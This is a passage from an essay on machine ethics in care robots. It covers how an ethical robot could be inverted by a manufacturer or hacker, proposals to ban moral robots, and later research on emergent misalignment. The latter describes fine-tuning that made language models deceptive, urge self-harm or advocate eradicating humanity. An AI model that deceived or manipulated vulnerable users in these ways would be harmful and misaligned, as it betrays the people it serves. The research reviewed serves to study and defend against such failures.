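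The 2018 paper lists three possible culprits in increasing order of seriousness: the manufacturer, then users and technicians, then hackers. Vanderelst and Winfield compare an unscrupulous manufacturer to Volkswagen, which cheated on diesel emissions, and say no technical steps would mitigate this risk. They call the damage to a company's reputation if it is found out "undoubtedly a significant disincentive", and expect ethical standards such as BS 8611 and those of the IEEE, an engineers' association, to "nudge" manufacturers in the right direction.

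"No technical steps" may be slightly too strong. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, a 2019 paper by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, including Winfield himself, describes two that might at least help outsiders catch a dishonest manufacturer. The first is to add a recorder to the Ethical Layer, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that logs how the layer reaches its decisions. The second is to write the decision-making part as explicit logical rules, so that a program called a model checker can test its possible decisions against a code of ethics.

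The model checker offers little protection against a manufacturer that chooses unethical settings. It can prove that a robot follows the code it has been given, which in the demonstration was Asimov's laws, but a competitive robot would presumably also pass if the manufacturer supplied a competitive code. Bremner and colleagues say they cannot show that a robot always does the right thing, only that "its actions are taken for the right reasons", and somebody still has to decide which reasons are right.

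The recorder is more promising. If the care robot recommended an alarm at nine in the evening, the log might show that the robot had compared several times of day and chosen the one when the woman was least likely to refuse. But investigators must be able to read the log. Bremner and colleagues complain that companies whose vehicles already have recorders have allowed only their own experts to see the data, and want outsiders to have access. The manufacturer could also tamper with the recorder it installs.

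In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, the Andersons insist that a machine should act on an explicit principle that people can examine, along with the cases that produced it. Anyone who read the pill-reminding robot's principle could then see whether the manufacturer had lowered the threshold for reminding patients about vitamins, but only if the robot actually uses the published principle.

The next risk comes from settings that users or support engineers can adjust. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine rules stored in a format that a user could edit, such as a script. A son tired of emergency calls about his mother might raise the robot's threshold for reporting a fall. The proposed remedy, hard-coding the ethics, would stop him, but it would also prevent his mother from correcting a setting that did not suit her.

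Hard-coding would not stop hackers. Security researchers had already broken into ordinary cars by 2018. An attacker could hijack driverless cars with or without explicit ethics, but Vanderelst and Winfield argue that the ethical ones would be much easier to turn into weapons. An explicitly ethical robot directs its behaviour through a few rules, which makes it "uniquely vulnerable".

For example, an ethical car might score each manoeuvre by how badly it would hurt the people nearby. To do this, it must detect pedestrians and predict where they will walk. An attacker who reversed the score could use these abilities without having to build them. However, an ordinary driverless car also needs them to avoid pedestrians. How much the ethical rules add to the danger would depend on how the ordinary car makes its decisions, which the paper does not discuss.

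The proposed defences are encryption and a check against a secure server. In the paper's 2016 preprint, a failed check shuts down the whole robot, while in the 2018 version it switches off only the ethics and the robot keeps running as an ordinary one.

If the whole robot shuts down, a broken internet connection could leave the woman without her pill reminders, and an attacker could stop an entire fleet by blocking the server. If only the ethics switches off, an attacker who blocks the server can remove the robot's ethical protections but can't replace them with something worse. For a car at speed, switching off only the ethics is probably safer, provided that the car is safe without it. But then the manufacturer has to build a robot that people could accept without explicit ethics, which weakens the case for adding it.

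Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineers alone cannot guarantee the security of ethical robots, because determined hackers might break in despite safeguards. They say regulators and legislators will have to help.

### The same experiment, two conclusions

Winfield has changed his mind about ethical robots more than once. In 2013 he wrote on Robohub that two years earlier he had thought robots could not be ethical. He credited his collaborator Michael Fisher with persuading him otherwise, in "a slow conversion from sceptic to believer". He also asked whether ethical robots might open a Pandora's box, by which he meant that people might come to think a robot with some moral agency deserved rights. He thought the benefits far outweighed that risk.

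The 2016 preprint on the shell game comes from researchers who describe themselves as "advocating for ethical robots". It warns that without governance backed by legislation, ethical robots would increase the risk of malpractice, and concludes that we need ethical roboticists at least as much as ethical robots. On Robohub that August, Winfield still held that the benefits far outweighed the risks, and that with driverless cars there might be no choice. To counter the danger, he proposed making hacking impossible, with a server that issues each robot a cryptographic "ethics ticket" to enable its ethical functions. In another post, *How ethical is your ethical robot*, he wrote that explicit ethical agents have "huge potential for good".

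The 2018 paper reports the same experiments, with the same formula and the same three rules, but concludes that "even with strong ethical governance" the risks are great enough to raise serious doubts about putting ethical decisions into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. It also returns to the image of Pandora's box, this time full of unethical robots. Winfield wrote on Robohub that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but added, "Now I'm not so sure."

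In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield thought that good governance could make ethical robots acceptable, but by 2018 they doubted that it would be enough. They changed their view because they judged the risk differently, not because of a new result, and the biggest addition to the paper was the discussion of hacking. They had already doubted in the 2016 preprint that an authentication server would deter a determined hacker, which fits poorly with Winfield's confidence in the idea on Robohub that year. Someone who trusts encryption more than Winfield now does could accept everything in the experiment and still hold his earlier view.

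The doubt about driverless cars applies only partly to the care robot. A hacker could make the robot report that the woman it looks after has taken her heart tablet when she has not. But the robot is much lighter than a car, so it could do less physical damage, and the more likely danger is a manufacturer that wants to sell her things. The 2018 paper ranks unscrupulous manufacturers as the least serious of the three risks and expects concern for their reputation to provide much of the restraint. If that restraint turns out to be weak, the case against giving her an ethical robot is stronger than the paper suggests, and the main reason is exploitation by the manufacturer rather than hacking.

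### Research without a product

Winfield kept building ethical robots after 2018, as the recorder and the model checker show. In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, he describes the research as a scientific effort to find out whether engineers can model moral behaviour on a computer, and says he remains sceptical about using such machines in the real world. In the same paper, Adam Poulsen argues that people worry about the misuse of every new technology, and that the possibility of misuse is not a good reason to stop the research. Winfield could agree, because a laboratory prototype has no customers to exploit.

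Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019), introducing an issue of the *Proceedings of the IEEE* on machine ethics, wrote that even if engineers can build ethical machines, it is far from obvious that they should. Besides misuse, they mention two risks, drawing on Cave and colleagues. The machines might themselves deserve moral consideration, and people who leave moral decisions to machines might become worse at making them. In a 2025 talk, Winfield still thought that engineers probably should not build ethical robots.

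The 2019 article also recommends a way to govern explicitly ethical machines if anyone puts them into use. A panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and civil society representatives would examine the machine's rules, or the training cases if it learns its rules. The machine would log every ethical decision. People would review all of these decisions during a probationary period, and afterwards investigate only accidents and near misses.

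A probation period would probably catch a care robot that pressed people to buy fall alarms from its first day. But a manufacturer that can update the robot's software could wait until the probation ended and then make it start selling them. If an old woman then bought an alarm she didn't need, there would be no accident to prompt anyone to read the robot's log.

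## The case for safe robots that leave moral decisions to people

Review panels and ethics logs are needed only if a robot makes ethical decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would rather leave those decisions to people.

In 2018, van Wynsberghe and Robbins examined the reasons machine ethicists had offered for artificial moral agents and found none good enough. Some ethicists had argued, for instance, that such machines are inevitable, or that they would prevent harm, win public trust or reason better than people do.

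### Moral situations and moral roles

Worldwide sales of professional service robots rose from 32,939 in 2014 to 41,060 in 2015, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots will keep moving into places where people can get hurt. But they deny that these robots have to reason about ethics. Being in a morally charged situation, they say, is different from being given a moral role. For example, a therapy dog in a care home is in a morally charged situation because it could harm a frail resident. Its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to be moral.

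Their other example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for patterns of breathing and speech that go with a heart attack. Lives depend on these calls, but Corti passes its result to the operator, who still makes the moral decision about what to do.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue mainly against the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, who holds that robots need moral competence because almost any everyday situation can become morally charged if a robot's action or inaction could harm someone. They reply that this argument covers too many machines. A household gadget that leaks personal data can get its owner blackmailed or refused a mortgage, so by Scheutz's reasoning fridges and kettles would need moral competence too.

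The distinction is useful, but Corti is an easy case. Fabio Fossa, in Poulsen and colleagues, points out that Corti isn't autonomous, since a person finishes the job. In his view, the moral role comes with the task, so if an emergency service automated the whole job, including the decision to send an ambulance, the machine would take over the moral part of the operator's work, whatever it was called. The Andersons add that they never wanted machines to take over every such role.

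Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept Fossa's point and say that the service should keep its operators. The disagreement is then about which jobs to automate completely. Corti works because an operator is already on the line, but when the 82-year-old woman's care robot detects a thud from the bathroom at three in the morning, nobody is there to decide how it should respond. The manufacturer could pay staff to look through the robot's camera and decide, which would cost money and reduce her privacy. Otherwise the robot has to follow a rule that somebody wrote beforehand.

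Advisory systems have settings too. If a program like Corti alerts the operator only above a certain level of risk, somebody chose that level, and the operator may never learn which calls fell just below it.

### Safe design and restricted use

Engineers have usually dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or limiting where people use them. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that machine ethicists are the first to propose moral reasoning as the answer to a safety problem. They apply the same reasoning about limits to unpredictable machines. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know its next move, but this harms nobody because the program can only play Go.

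This approach could prevent a fair amount of exploitation. A care robot that can't take orders and keeps no record of when its owner is tired can't make the evening sales pitch for a fall alarm, whatever its settings. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins count the misuse of personal data as a possible harm, so they could call these restrictions safety features. But the manufacturer has to choose the restrictions, which would reduce its revenue and remove some of the memory that makes the robot good company.

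Formosa and Ryan call the choice between safe and moral robots a false dichotomy, because a robot can be both and sometimes needs to be. Poulsen's example of such a robot is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the controls but takes them back if she is about to hit something. The design is sensible, but it doesn't obviously need ethical reasoning, since a fixed rule giving her control except when a collision is near would produce the same behavior.

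Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking at home with her partner. When he turns violent, she runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine won't start. They use the story to show how hard it is to program a machine to prevent misuse. But the breathalyser is a safety feature that works as designed and does no moral reasoning, and it leaves her with her attacker. The example is therefore at least as much a problem for safe design as for moral machines. A better lock might have an override that starts the engine and alerts the police, which would leave the decision to her.

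They also ask whether a robot should bring an elderly person a fourth glass of wine. In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, the philosopher Erica Neely says she thinks it depends on what the robot is for. A robot that serves as a second pair of hands is a tool, like a grabber for reaching high shelves, and should fetch the wine. A care robot that the person has accepted to look after her health should probably refuse, unless she is dying and the aim is to keep her comfortable.

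Leaving moral decisions to people doesn't settle which people should make them. A woman may want wine, her son may have told the robot not to bring it, and her doctor may have set a limit of two glasses. Whoever programs the robot has to decide whose instruction it follows, and that decision is an ethics setting even if the robot does no ethical reasoning.

### Jobs that need moral judgement

In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, compares giving robots some ethical ability with limiting where people use them. She sees something to gain from both but thinks limiting their use is more responsible, and she would keep robots out of some jobs altogether.

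Sharkey thinks a job needs a morally competent decision-maker when the right answer is ambiguous and depends on understanding the people involved. A robot nanny faces such decisions when it chooses between praising a child and stopping her, as does a robot that cares for an old person, but cash machines and autopilots don't. Sharkey also mentions a robot bartender, which might have to judge who has had enough to drink.

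This is stricter than van Wynsberghe and Robbins's position. They would let a robot into a care home as long as it had no moral role, while Sharkey seems to think that caring for someone involves moral judgement throughout. On her view, the robot in the flat could presumably carry the shopping, but it shouldn't be in charge of looking after the woman.

Sharkey's 2017 point that robots lacked robust understanding of natural language is now weaker, because today's language models have largely removed that obstacle. Her argument about testing has held up better. She doubts some machine ethicists' suggestion that testing will reveal what a moral machine can't do, because a developer is "likely to be more concerned with showing its strengths". A company selling a robot has even more reason to choose tests the robot will do well on.

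### Whether a machine can be a moral agent

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, agree that nobody needs artificial moral agents but think the critics should give deeper reasons. They draw on Aristotle's distinction between production and action. A chess program is engaged in production, because its goal of winning lies outside the player and concerns only chess. Moral action is supposed to make the agent good, and it covers the whole of life. A robot can choose how to reach a goal, but somebody else has to set the goal. They think calling a cash machine honest is the same sort of mistake as a child calling her doll good.

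They also argue that moral machines are not inevitable, because people decide whether to build and release them. Similarly, governments that own landmines have no duty to use them or to invent better ones. In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, Winfield agrees that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable.

The Aristotelian argument is a good reason not to call a robot virtuous, but it bears less on whether a pill-reminding robot should take a patient's autonomy into account. The Andersons want their robots to behave acceptably rather than to be virtuous. Sison and Redín themselves keep Formosa and Ryan's advice to judge each use in its context, which they compare to Aristotle's practical wisdom.

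Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist whom van Wynsberghe and Robbins count as an ally, is also less opposed to explicit ethics than she may appear. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argues that robots should be "servants you own" and that it would be wrong to let people think of them as persons. She has since said in Imaginary Worlds' *The Robot Uprising* that she regrets the title, because people took it to mean that robots could be human and that we should treat them badly.

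In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) argues that people remain responsible for what a robot does because they control when and how they create it. But she has no doubt that programmers can make machines recognise socially acceptable actions and consider this when choosing what to do. She objects to building a machine that would choose the worse action unless we punished it. She could probably accept the Andersons' pill-reminding robot, provided nobody blamed it for its mistakes. Fossa similarly thinks that critics such as Bryson reject robots as responsible agents, but that their arguments leave room for tools that respect moral constraints.

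### The word "moral" as a selling point

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object that calling a robot "moral" invites its user to believe that it cares about her or has feelings. This could make the robot more desirable and raise profits, but it would draw her into a one-sided relationship based on deception. They want manufacturers to call a robot "safe" if safety is the aim, and machine ethicists to explain what else they mean by "moral" if they mean more than safety.

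Suppose the manufacturer markets the woman's robot as an "ethical companion". When it recommends the fall alarm, she may treat the advice as coming from a friend with a conscience. The label would then make an unethical setting more profitable, because she would be less likely to suspect a sales pitch.

Bryson has a related worry that marketers and operators could use talk of moral machines to shed their own responsibility. She also fears that customers could be "fooled into wasting resources needed by their children or parents". There is some evidence that blame can shift in this way. In *Artificial Moral Agents* (2025), Reiter, Norman and colleagues report research in which people who saw harm by an AI system as intentional often blamed the system as well as its developers and the company. If a robot pressured an old woman into buying something, its manufacturer might therefore benefit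 from customers placing some of the blame on the robot.

Calling a robot ethical can mislead people even when nobody is selling it. In *This “Ethical Trap” is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2016) examined the publicity about Winfield's experiment with the hole and concluded that it was misleading to suggest that the robot made ethical decisions. They argue that a decision is ethical only if it is part of a process through which the agent develops ethical expertise. As Sharkey explains, the robot would have to be able to reconsider its decisions and reprogram itself to do better, which Winfield's robot couldn't do.

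It is odd to require that an ethical decision involve more than following fixed rules if the main aim is for robots to behave well. A robot that treated every patient perfectly by following fixed rules would never make an ethical decision, while one that kept rewriting its rules might, though it would be much harder to inspect. Sharkey's simpler remedy is to describe each system by what it does. She would say that the Andersons' work is about patient reminders, that Winfield's is about safety, and that Arkin's software for autonomous weapons is a military situation advisor.

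Neely objects that "moral" needn't suggest feelings. Kant's ethics, for example, depends on reason alone, so in principle a machine without feelings could follow it. She is right about the philosophy, but most people who see "ethical" on a box won't understand the word in Kant's sense. Winfield defends the word by appealing to intentions. If you stop a distracted child from walking into a hole, you keep her safe, but you also do something good, because you meant to help. Robots have no intentions, he says, but their designers do. That may justify the word for Winfield's robots, since he has published what they do and why, but a customer knows much less about the intentions of a company's designers.

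A robot that pretends to care may not always be deceptive. Formosa and Ryan compare it to an actor, whose feigned grief doesn't deceive people who know it is a performance, though they make an exception for young children. Alejandro Rosas, in Poulsen and colleagues, would let care robots imitate feelings as long as real ethical principles guide what they do. A robot that used a warm voice to sell alarms would fail his test, but its owner couldn't tell that from the voice.

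Nobody in this exchange has shown how much the word "moral" affects sales. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say only that it could raise them, and Winfield, who doubts that moral machines would win more trust, notes that there have been no proper field trials. People's wishes seem mixed. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, 16 participants, or 19%, raised concerns about morality. One said that a robot must have "some kind of morality" to stop people from using it to harm others. Another asked who could say that the programmer's moral views were right. Researchers could test the label's effect by offering customers identical robots, some labelled "ethical" and some "safe", and recording which they buy and which robots' advice they follow.

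Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also ask what the public would be trusting in a moral robot. If it is the algorithm, people need to be able to examine how it works. If it is the designers, people need a code of conduct they can read, and if it is the development process, people need certification like Fairtrade's for coffee. A manufacturer can label a robot "moral" without providing any of these.

### What the moratorium covers

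Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose a moratorium on the "commercialization of robots claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". Academics could keep studying such robots, so the proposal would not have stopped Winfield's experiments or the Andersons' work with Nao. The ban might also not cover an army that built one for its own use, since the army would not be selling it. In their abstract, they go a little further and would also halt commercial development of these robots until machine ethicists give good reasons for it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins don't say who would judge those reasons.

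It is reasonable to ask researchers who say that moral machines are necessary to prove it, but a lack of proof isn't enough to justify a ban. Toymakers don't have to prove that the world needs another toy. People are generally presumed free to choose their own work and buy what they like, so anyone who wants to forbid a sale has to show that it would do harm that milder measures couldn't prevent. If some manufacturers lie about their robots' morals to increase profits, a government can punish them without stopping honest firms from selling.

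Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention the loss of people's moral skills as one harm. Formosa and Ryan reply that this becomes a concern only if such machines are widespread and people hand over much of their moral work to them. The risk is a reason to be careful about how many robots people use, and for what, but a weak reason to ban the first sale. Deception is a better reason for a ban, though advertising rules might deal with much of it.

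The presumption in favour of sales is strongest when an informed adult buys a robot for herself. It is weaker when a care home buys the robot and the residents have to live with it, or when the buyer cannot find out whose interests the settings favour. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say they want to protect the "indirect user" as well as the consumer, and the buyer's consent does not protect a resident with dementia, for example. For robots sold to work with people like her, it seems reasonable to make the manufacturer show that the robots do more good than harm, as a drug company must for a new medicine.

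### Robots built on models that refuse requests

In 2019 Winfield called the plea to halt commercial development premature because that development "has not started at all". He meant robots with ethics functions like those of the laboratory prototypes. Since then, developers have trained commercial language models to refuse many harmful requests, and robot makers have started to build on these models, so it is no longer clear which products the proposed halt would cover.

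Van Wynsberghe and Robbins count a robot as an artificial moral agent only if its moral reasoning goes beyond safety and security. If a care robot refuses to tell a confused visitor how to mix two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas, that is arguably just a safety decision. The robot has gone beyond safety if it refuses to help a son write a message that will frighten his mother into changing her will. The same AI model might refuse both requests, even if its maker never wrote a rule about wills.

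Formosa and Ryan say that a neural network trained on ethical data is potentially an explicit ethical agent, because it can adjust its behaviour to new situations. By that test, the moratorium could cover a large share of the robots that run on language models. A manufacturer could comply by using a much simpler system. It could also try to remove the training that makes the model refuse, but then the robot would help the son.

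The proposal's wording supports a narrower reading, in which it covers only robots whose makers claim that they can reason about ethics. This would be easier to enforce, and it would stop sales of the "ethical companion". But a manufacturer could comply by dropping the claim from its marketing, and could still sell the robot that waits until its owner is tired and then recommends a fall alarm.

The research literature offers little help in choosing between these readings. Reiter and colleagues link the debate to the spread of models such as ChatGPT, but they discuss moral agents mainly as a future possibility. Of the ten recent papers they reviewed, one advocates such agents, two oppose them and seven are neutral. A single reviewer found the papers, partly by following citations, so these counts aren't a reliable measure of opinion in the field. Reiter and colleagues do suggest that policies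 could keep people involved in morally sensitive decisions.

That suggestion fits van Wynsberghe and Robbins's own distinction better than their moratorium does. A ban could apply to roles instead of robots, and list the decisions a robot may not make without a person's confirmation, such as whether to feed a patient who refuses food. The ban would apply whether the robot used a language model or a page of rules, and however it was labelled. An inspector could check whether the robot asked for confirmation.

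Such a list could not cover everything. A robot that chats with someone all evening constantly decides what to mention and when, and nobody will confirm each remark. Whether to bring up the fall alarm at nine o'clock is one of those small decisions. If people don't want the robot to make it, the simplest rule is probably that a care robot may not sell anything to the person it looks after.

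## Does built-in ethics make a robot easier to misuse?

A rule against using a care robot to sell things to the person it looks after would protect her whether or not the robot had built-in ethics. But if those ethics made the robot easier to use against her, that would be a separate reason to leave them out. Comparing three versions of the robot helps show whether they do.

A pill dispenser gives a woman her pills at fixed times and stores nothing about her except her prescription. A companion robot stores her conversations and can predict when she will be tired and what she will agree to, but has no ethical rules. An ethical robot makes the same predictions and also scores its possible actions by how well they serve her.

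A dishonest manufacturer could do much more harm with the ethical robot than with the dispenser. But it could do most of that harm with the companion too, because the evening sales pitch depends on knowing when she is tired. Ethics adds only the risk of harm that the manufacturer could do with the ethical robot but not with the companion.

The shell game, in which one changed line of code turned a helpful robot into a cheat, doesn't measure that difference, because Vanderelst and Winfield tested no robot that could predict people but had no ethics. They might answer that a firm can't build an ethical robot without also building a model of people. That reply is fair if the firm would otherwise have sold the dispenser. It is weaker if the firm would have built the companion anyway, and designers of care robots already add memory and personalised conversation because users like them.

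Alejandro Rosas, in Poulsen and colleagues' paper, is more worried about machines like the companion. He argues that it would be unwise to build a machine that can learn all about people and the harms that might befall them without also teaching it "that harms are bad". But Rosas is describing a far more capable machine acting on its own, so his argument doesn't cover a manufacturer that gives a robot bad aims on purpose.

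How much the difference matters depends on who is misusing the robot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programmer needs 5,000 hours to make the dispenser sell unnecessary alarms to tired people, 40 hours to make the companion do it, and one hour to make the ethical robot do it. Modelling people then accounts for nearly all of the time saved. The other 39 hours, saved by starting with the ethical robot instead of the companion, could decide whether a hacker with one night's access succeeds. At £100 an hour, they would save the manufacturer £3,900, or 39p a robot if it sells 10,000.

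### Why ethics might add to the danger

The main technical argument is that a robot like Winfield's holds its rules in a few lines of code, which he calls "a single point of vulnerability" in Poulsen and colleagues' paper. The Ethical Layer can also overrule the rest of the controller, so anyone who alters those lines gains control of everything the robot does. To corrupt the companion, by contrast, a hacker might have to alter its reminders, conversation and emergency calls separately.

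But that depends on how the companion works. It might predict how long each possible remark would keep the woman talking and choose the one with the longest time. A hacker could then replace minutes of conversation with pounds spent, again by changing one line. The robot is vulnerable because it chooses every action by a single score, whether or not that score measures ethics. An engineer could build ethical checks into several parts of the robot, which would make them harder to corrupt all at once but also harder to inspect.

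Letting regulators inspect a robot's ethics also creates a risk. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) suggest writing those ethics in a standard computer language that regulators can read. They add that manufacturers would have to secure the file against hackers. A shared format would presumably help attackers too, since anyone who understood one company's rules could read every company's. However, manufacturers could let people read the file without letting them change it.

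Cave and colleagues also worry that a machine that is good at giving moral reasons for its actions could persuade people to accept harmful behaviour. The ethical robot might tell the woman that it would be failing in its duty if it let her go another night without an alarm, an appeal that is harder to refuse than an advertisement.

A companion that runs on a language model could produce the same sentence, because a robot can talk about duty without using any duties to make its decisions. But the ethical robot may have given her honest moral reasons for months, so she has better grounds for believing a dishonest one. Ethics seems to add a real danger here. It also adds some protection, because an investigator could check the ethical robot's explanation against its decision process. Cave and colleagues say that such explanations should at least partly reflect the reasoning behind the decision.

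Trust might also make people less careful. Vanderelst and Winfield ask whether ethical robots could "lull us into a false sense of security" while being more dangerous than robots without explicit ethics. In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, however, Winfield expects trust to come mainly from predictable behaviour. In his example, an old woman asks a robot what it would do if she fell, and it later does just that. If he is right, a reliable companion robot without explicit ethics would earn as much trust as an ethical one.

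Both of his views could be correct if people rely on the label "ethical" when they buy a robot and on the robot's behaviour afterwards. The remedy would then be to control the label, since a company could leave out the ethics software and still call its robot ethical.

### Why it might add little, or even help

Any maker of companion products has commercial reasons to learn what keeps people talking and when they spend money. A manufacturer that sold the companion instead of the ethical robot would therefore still have everything it needed for the sales pitch.

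In Poulsen and colleagues, Erica Neely writes that "almost any object can be misused". Someone can drop a heavy object from a window onto a passer-by, but nobody concludes that all objects should be light. She was arguing against building moral machines to prevent misuse, which she thinks asks too much of a machine. Her point also counts against rejecting ethical robots merely because people could abuse them. But people do take precautions with some heavy objects, such as keeping them away from windows, and her point doesn't show that the ethical robot is no easier to abuse than the companion.

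Ethical reasoning might even make a robot harder to misuse. Cave and colleagues mention this possibility without explaining how it would work, but one way might be by helping the robot resist attacks made through conversation. Charisi and colleagues describe Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 and withdrew 16 hours later. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and they soon taught it, without touching its code, to make morally questionable statements. Fixed rules about what it could say would probably have helped. The ethical robot could likewise refuse when a son asks it to frighten his mother into changing her will, while the companion would obey him.

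Built-in ethics is a better safeguard against misuse if it stays fixed. Charisi and colleagues warn that people could gradually train a learning system away from moral behaviour by feeding it carefully chosen cases. Letting a robot learn its ethics from its users would therefore add another way to misuse it. People can also become irritated by good behaviour and switch it off. For example, if children discover that driverless cars slow down for them, they may make a game of it, and annoyed passengers may get the safeguard disabled.

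Hooker (2018) argues more ambitiously, in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, that a truly autonomous machine would protect its own ethics. He defines an action as behaviour that can be explained by the agent's own reasons, and he thinks those reasons must hold for everyone in the same position. Suppose someone lies because it is convenient. If everyone did this, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer be convenient. The liar's reasoning therefore contradicts itself, and Hooker concludes that the lie is not an action. On this view, a fully autonomous machine acts only on consistent reasons, so it is ethical by definition and "will not reprogram itself to circumvent ethics, because this is unethical."

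The evening sales pitch seems to fail Hooker's test. If every robot made its offers when people were too tired to refuse, people would learn to ignore offers made in the evening. So a robot that is autonomous in his sense would not decide for itself to make evening pitches.

But the manufacturer can reprogram the woman's robot, so the robot doesn't have to do it itself. Hooker expects people to repair ethical defects in their machines, and he thinks a fully autonomous robot would consent to being switched off for this. A manufacturer could call its sales software a repair. The altered robot would no longer count as autonomous by Hooker's definition, but that would not help the woman. Hooker accepts that some autonomous machines would turn out to be "clever scoundrels" and says that people will need safeguards against malfunction.

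### Whether trained models have a line to change

All of this concerns rules that a programmer can find. In a robot that runs on a large trained model, much of the good behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and no single number controls whether the robot behaves ethically.

Robert West and Roland Aydin nevertheless suspect that trained models also have something like the minus sign in the shell game. They set out the idea in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, a March 2025 opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*. Developers align a model, meaning they train it to act on their values, largely by teaching it to tell good answers from bad ones. West and Aydin argue that the better the model separates the two, the easier it may be for someone to swap them without damaging its other abilities.

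West and Aydin describe a paradox: aligning a model well may make it easier to misuse. They illustrate this with the model's internal state, the long list of numbers it computes before it answers. In a well-aligned model, the states that lead to good answers are clearly separate from those that lead to bad ones, so a single shift could move the model from one group to the other. In a poorly aligned model the groups overlap, and the same shift would work less reliably. West and Aydin think the paradox also applies when people manipulate a model's input or rewrite its output.

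The column reports no measurements of its own, and the comparison with the companion shows a gap in its argument. A model with no ethical training will help with a sales pitch as soon as someone asks, without having to be inverted. An ethical robot can hardly be easier to misuse than that, even if it is easy to corrupt. The paradox would matter more if a corrupted ethical robot ended up worse than the companion, perhaps because it could identify more precisely what would hurt someone, but West and Aydin don't show that this would happen.

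### Emergent misalignment

There is better evidence that a small change can have wide effects on a trained model. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that teaching a model one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, and they called this emergent misalignment. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws that the requests had not asked for. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated eradicating humanity.

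*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected afterwards because the results were interesting. The fairer figure is probably the 6% rate on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) also describes models that Betley's team trained for comparison. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had wanted for teaching. So the flawed code was not enough by itself, and it seems to matter that the examples showed an assistant harming someone without their knowledge.

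If so, a manufacturer that trained its robot on conversations in which an assistant quietly exploits tired customers might also get behavior it didn't want. The robot could start giving dangerous advice about medicines, for example, or telling customers to hurt themselves. That could expose the company, which only wanted a steady income from alarms. This is a guess, but it suggests a difference from the shell game, where the programmers knew exactly what their changed line would do.

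Later research suggests that a company couldn't rely on either outcome. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 openly available models. They trained the models on insecure code and, because any further training can slightly damage a model's behaviour, on secure code for comparison. They trained each open model twice on each kind of code. GPT-4o showed the effect again, most strongly on a test of deception, where its score worsened by 23.1 percentage points. But only two of the 12 open models, both very large, showed it in both runs. All 12 became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice instead, although this is less surprising because many test questions were about safety and harm.

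In five of the seven training runs on code that made open models misbehave broadly, Schreiber and Goldstein could have prevented this by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the task. This helps an honest company that wants to adapt a model safely. But it also means that broad misbehaviour may not expose a dishonest company, because a model can apparently learn the narrow bad habit first.

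### How far the effect reaches

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models in November 2026, using 13 sets of training examples and measuring eight kinds of bad behaviour. For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for the most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Matched training on harmless answers to the same prompts had almost no effect.

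The two newest models were the least affected. Developers might be getting better at preventing the problem, although Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method barely reached much of Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual design. The other new model, Gemma-4-31B, shifted by only 0.079 on average but by 0.425 on deception. If a model had deceived people in half the test cases beforehand, a shift of that size would raise the rate to 0.5 + 0.425 × 0.5, or about 71%. Deception is probably the most important of the eight behaviours for a robot that advises a lonely customer.

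A tester could easily miss this. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions but made the models more discriminatory. An inspector who asked only whether a care robot wanted to harm humanity might pass one that had become dishonest about alarms. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found broad but uneven damage in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They could partly predict where it would appear from the model's internal activity before the extra training, so inspectors might be able to look for weak spots in advance.

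Some of the evidence is also fragile. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training examples. Earlier research had suggested that a little good training quickly restores a misaligned model, but most of that recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. In the shell game, by contrast, anyone could restore the robot by deleting the minus sign.

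A trained model might still have something like a single point of failure. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models that researchers had misaligned separately and ranks their attention heads, the components that pass information between words, by how strongly they are linked to the bad behaviour. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every model, which suggests that different kinds of bad training affect some of the same heads. This doesn't show that changing those heads alone would corrupt a model, and defenders could monitor them too.

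### Whether better-aligned models fall further

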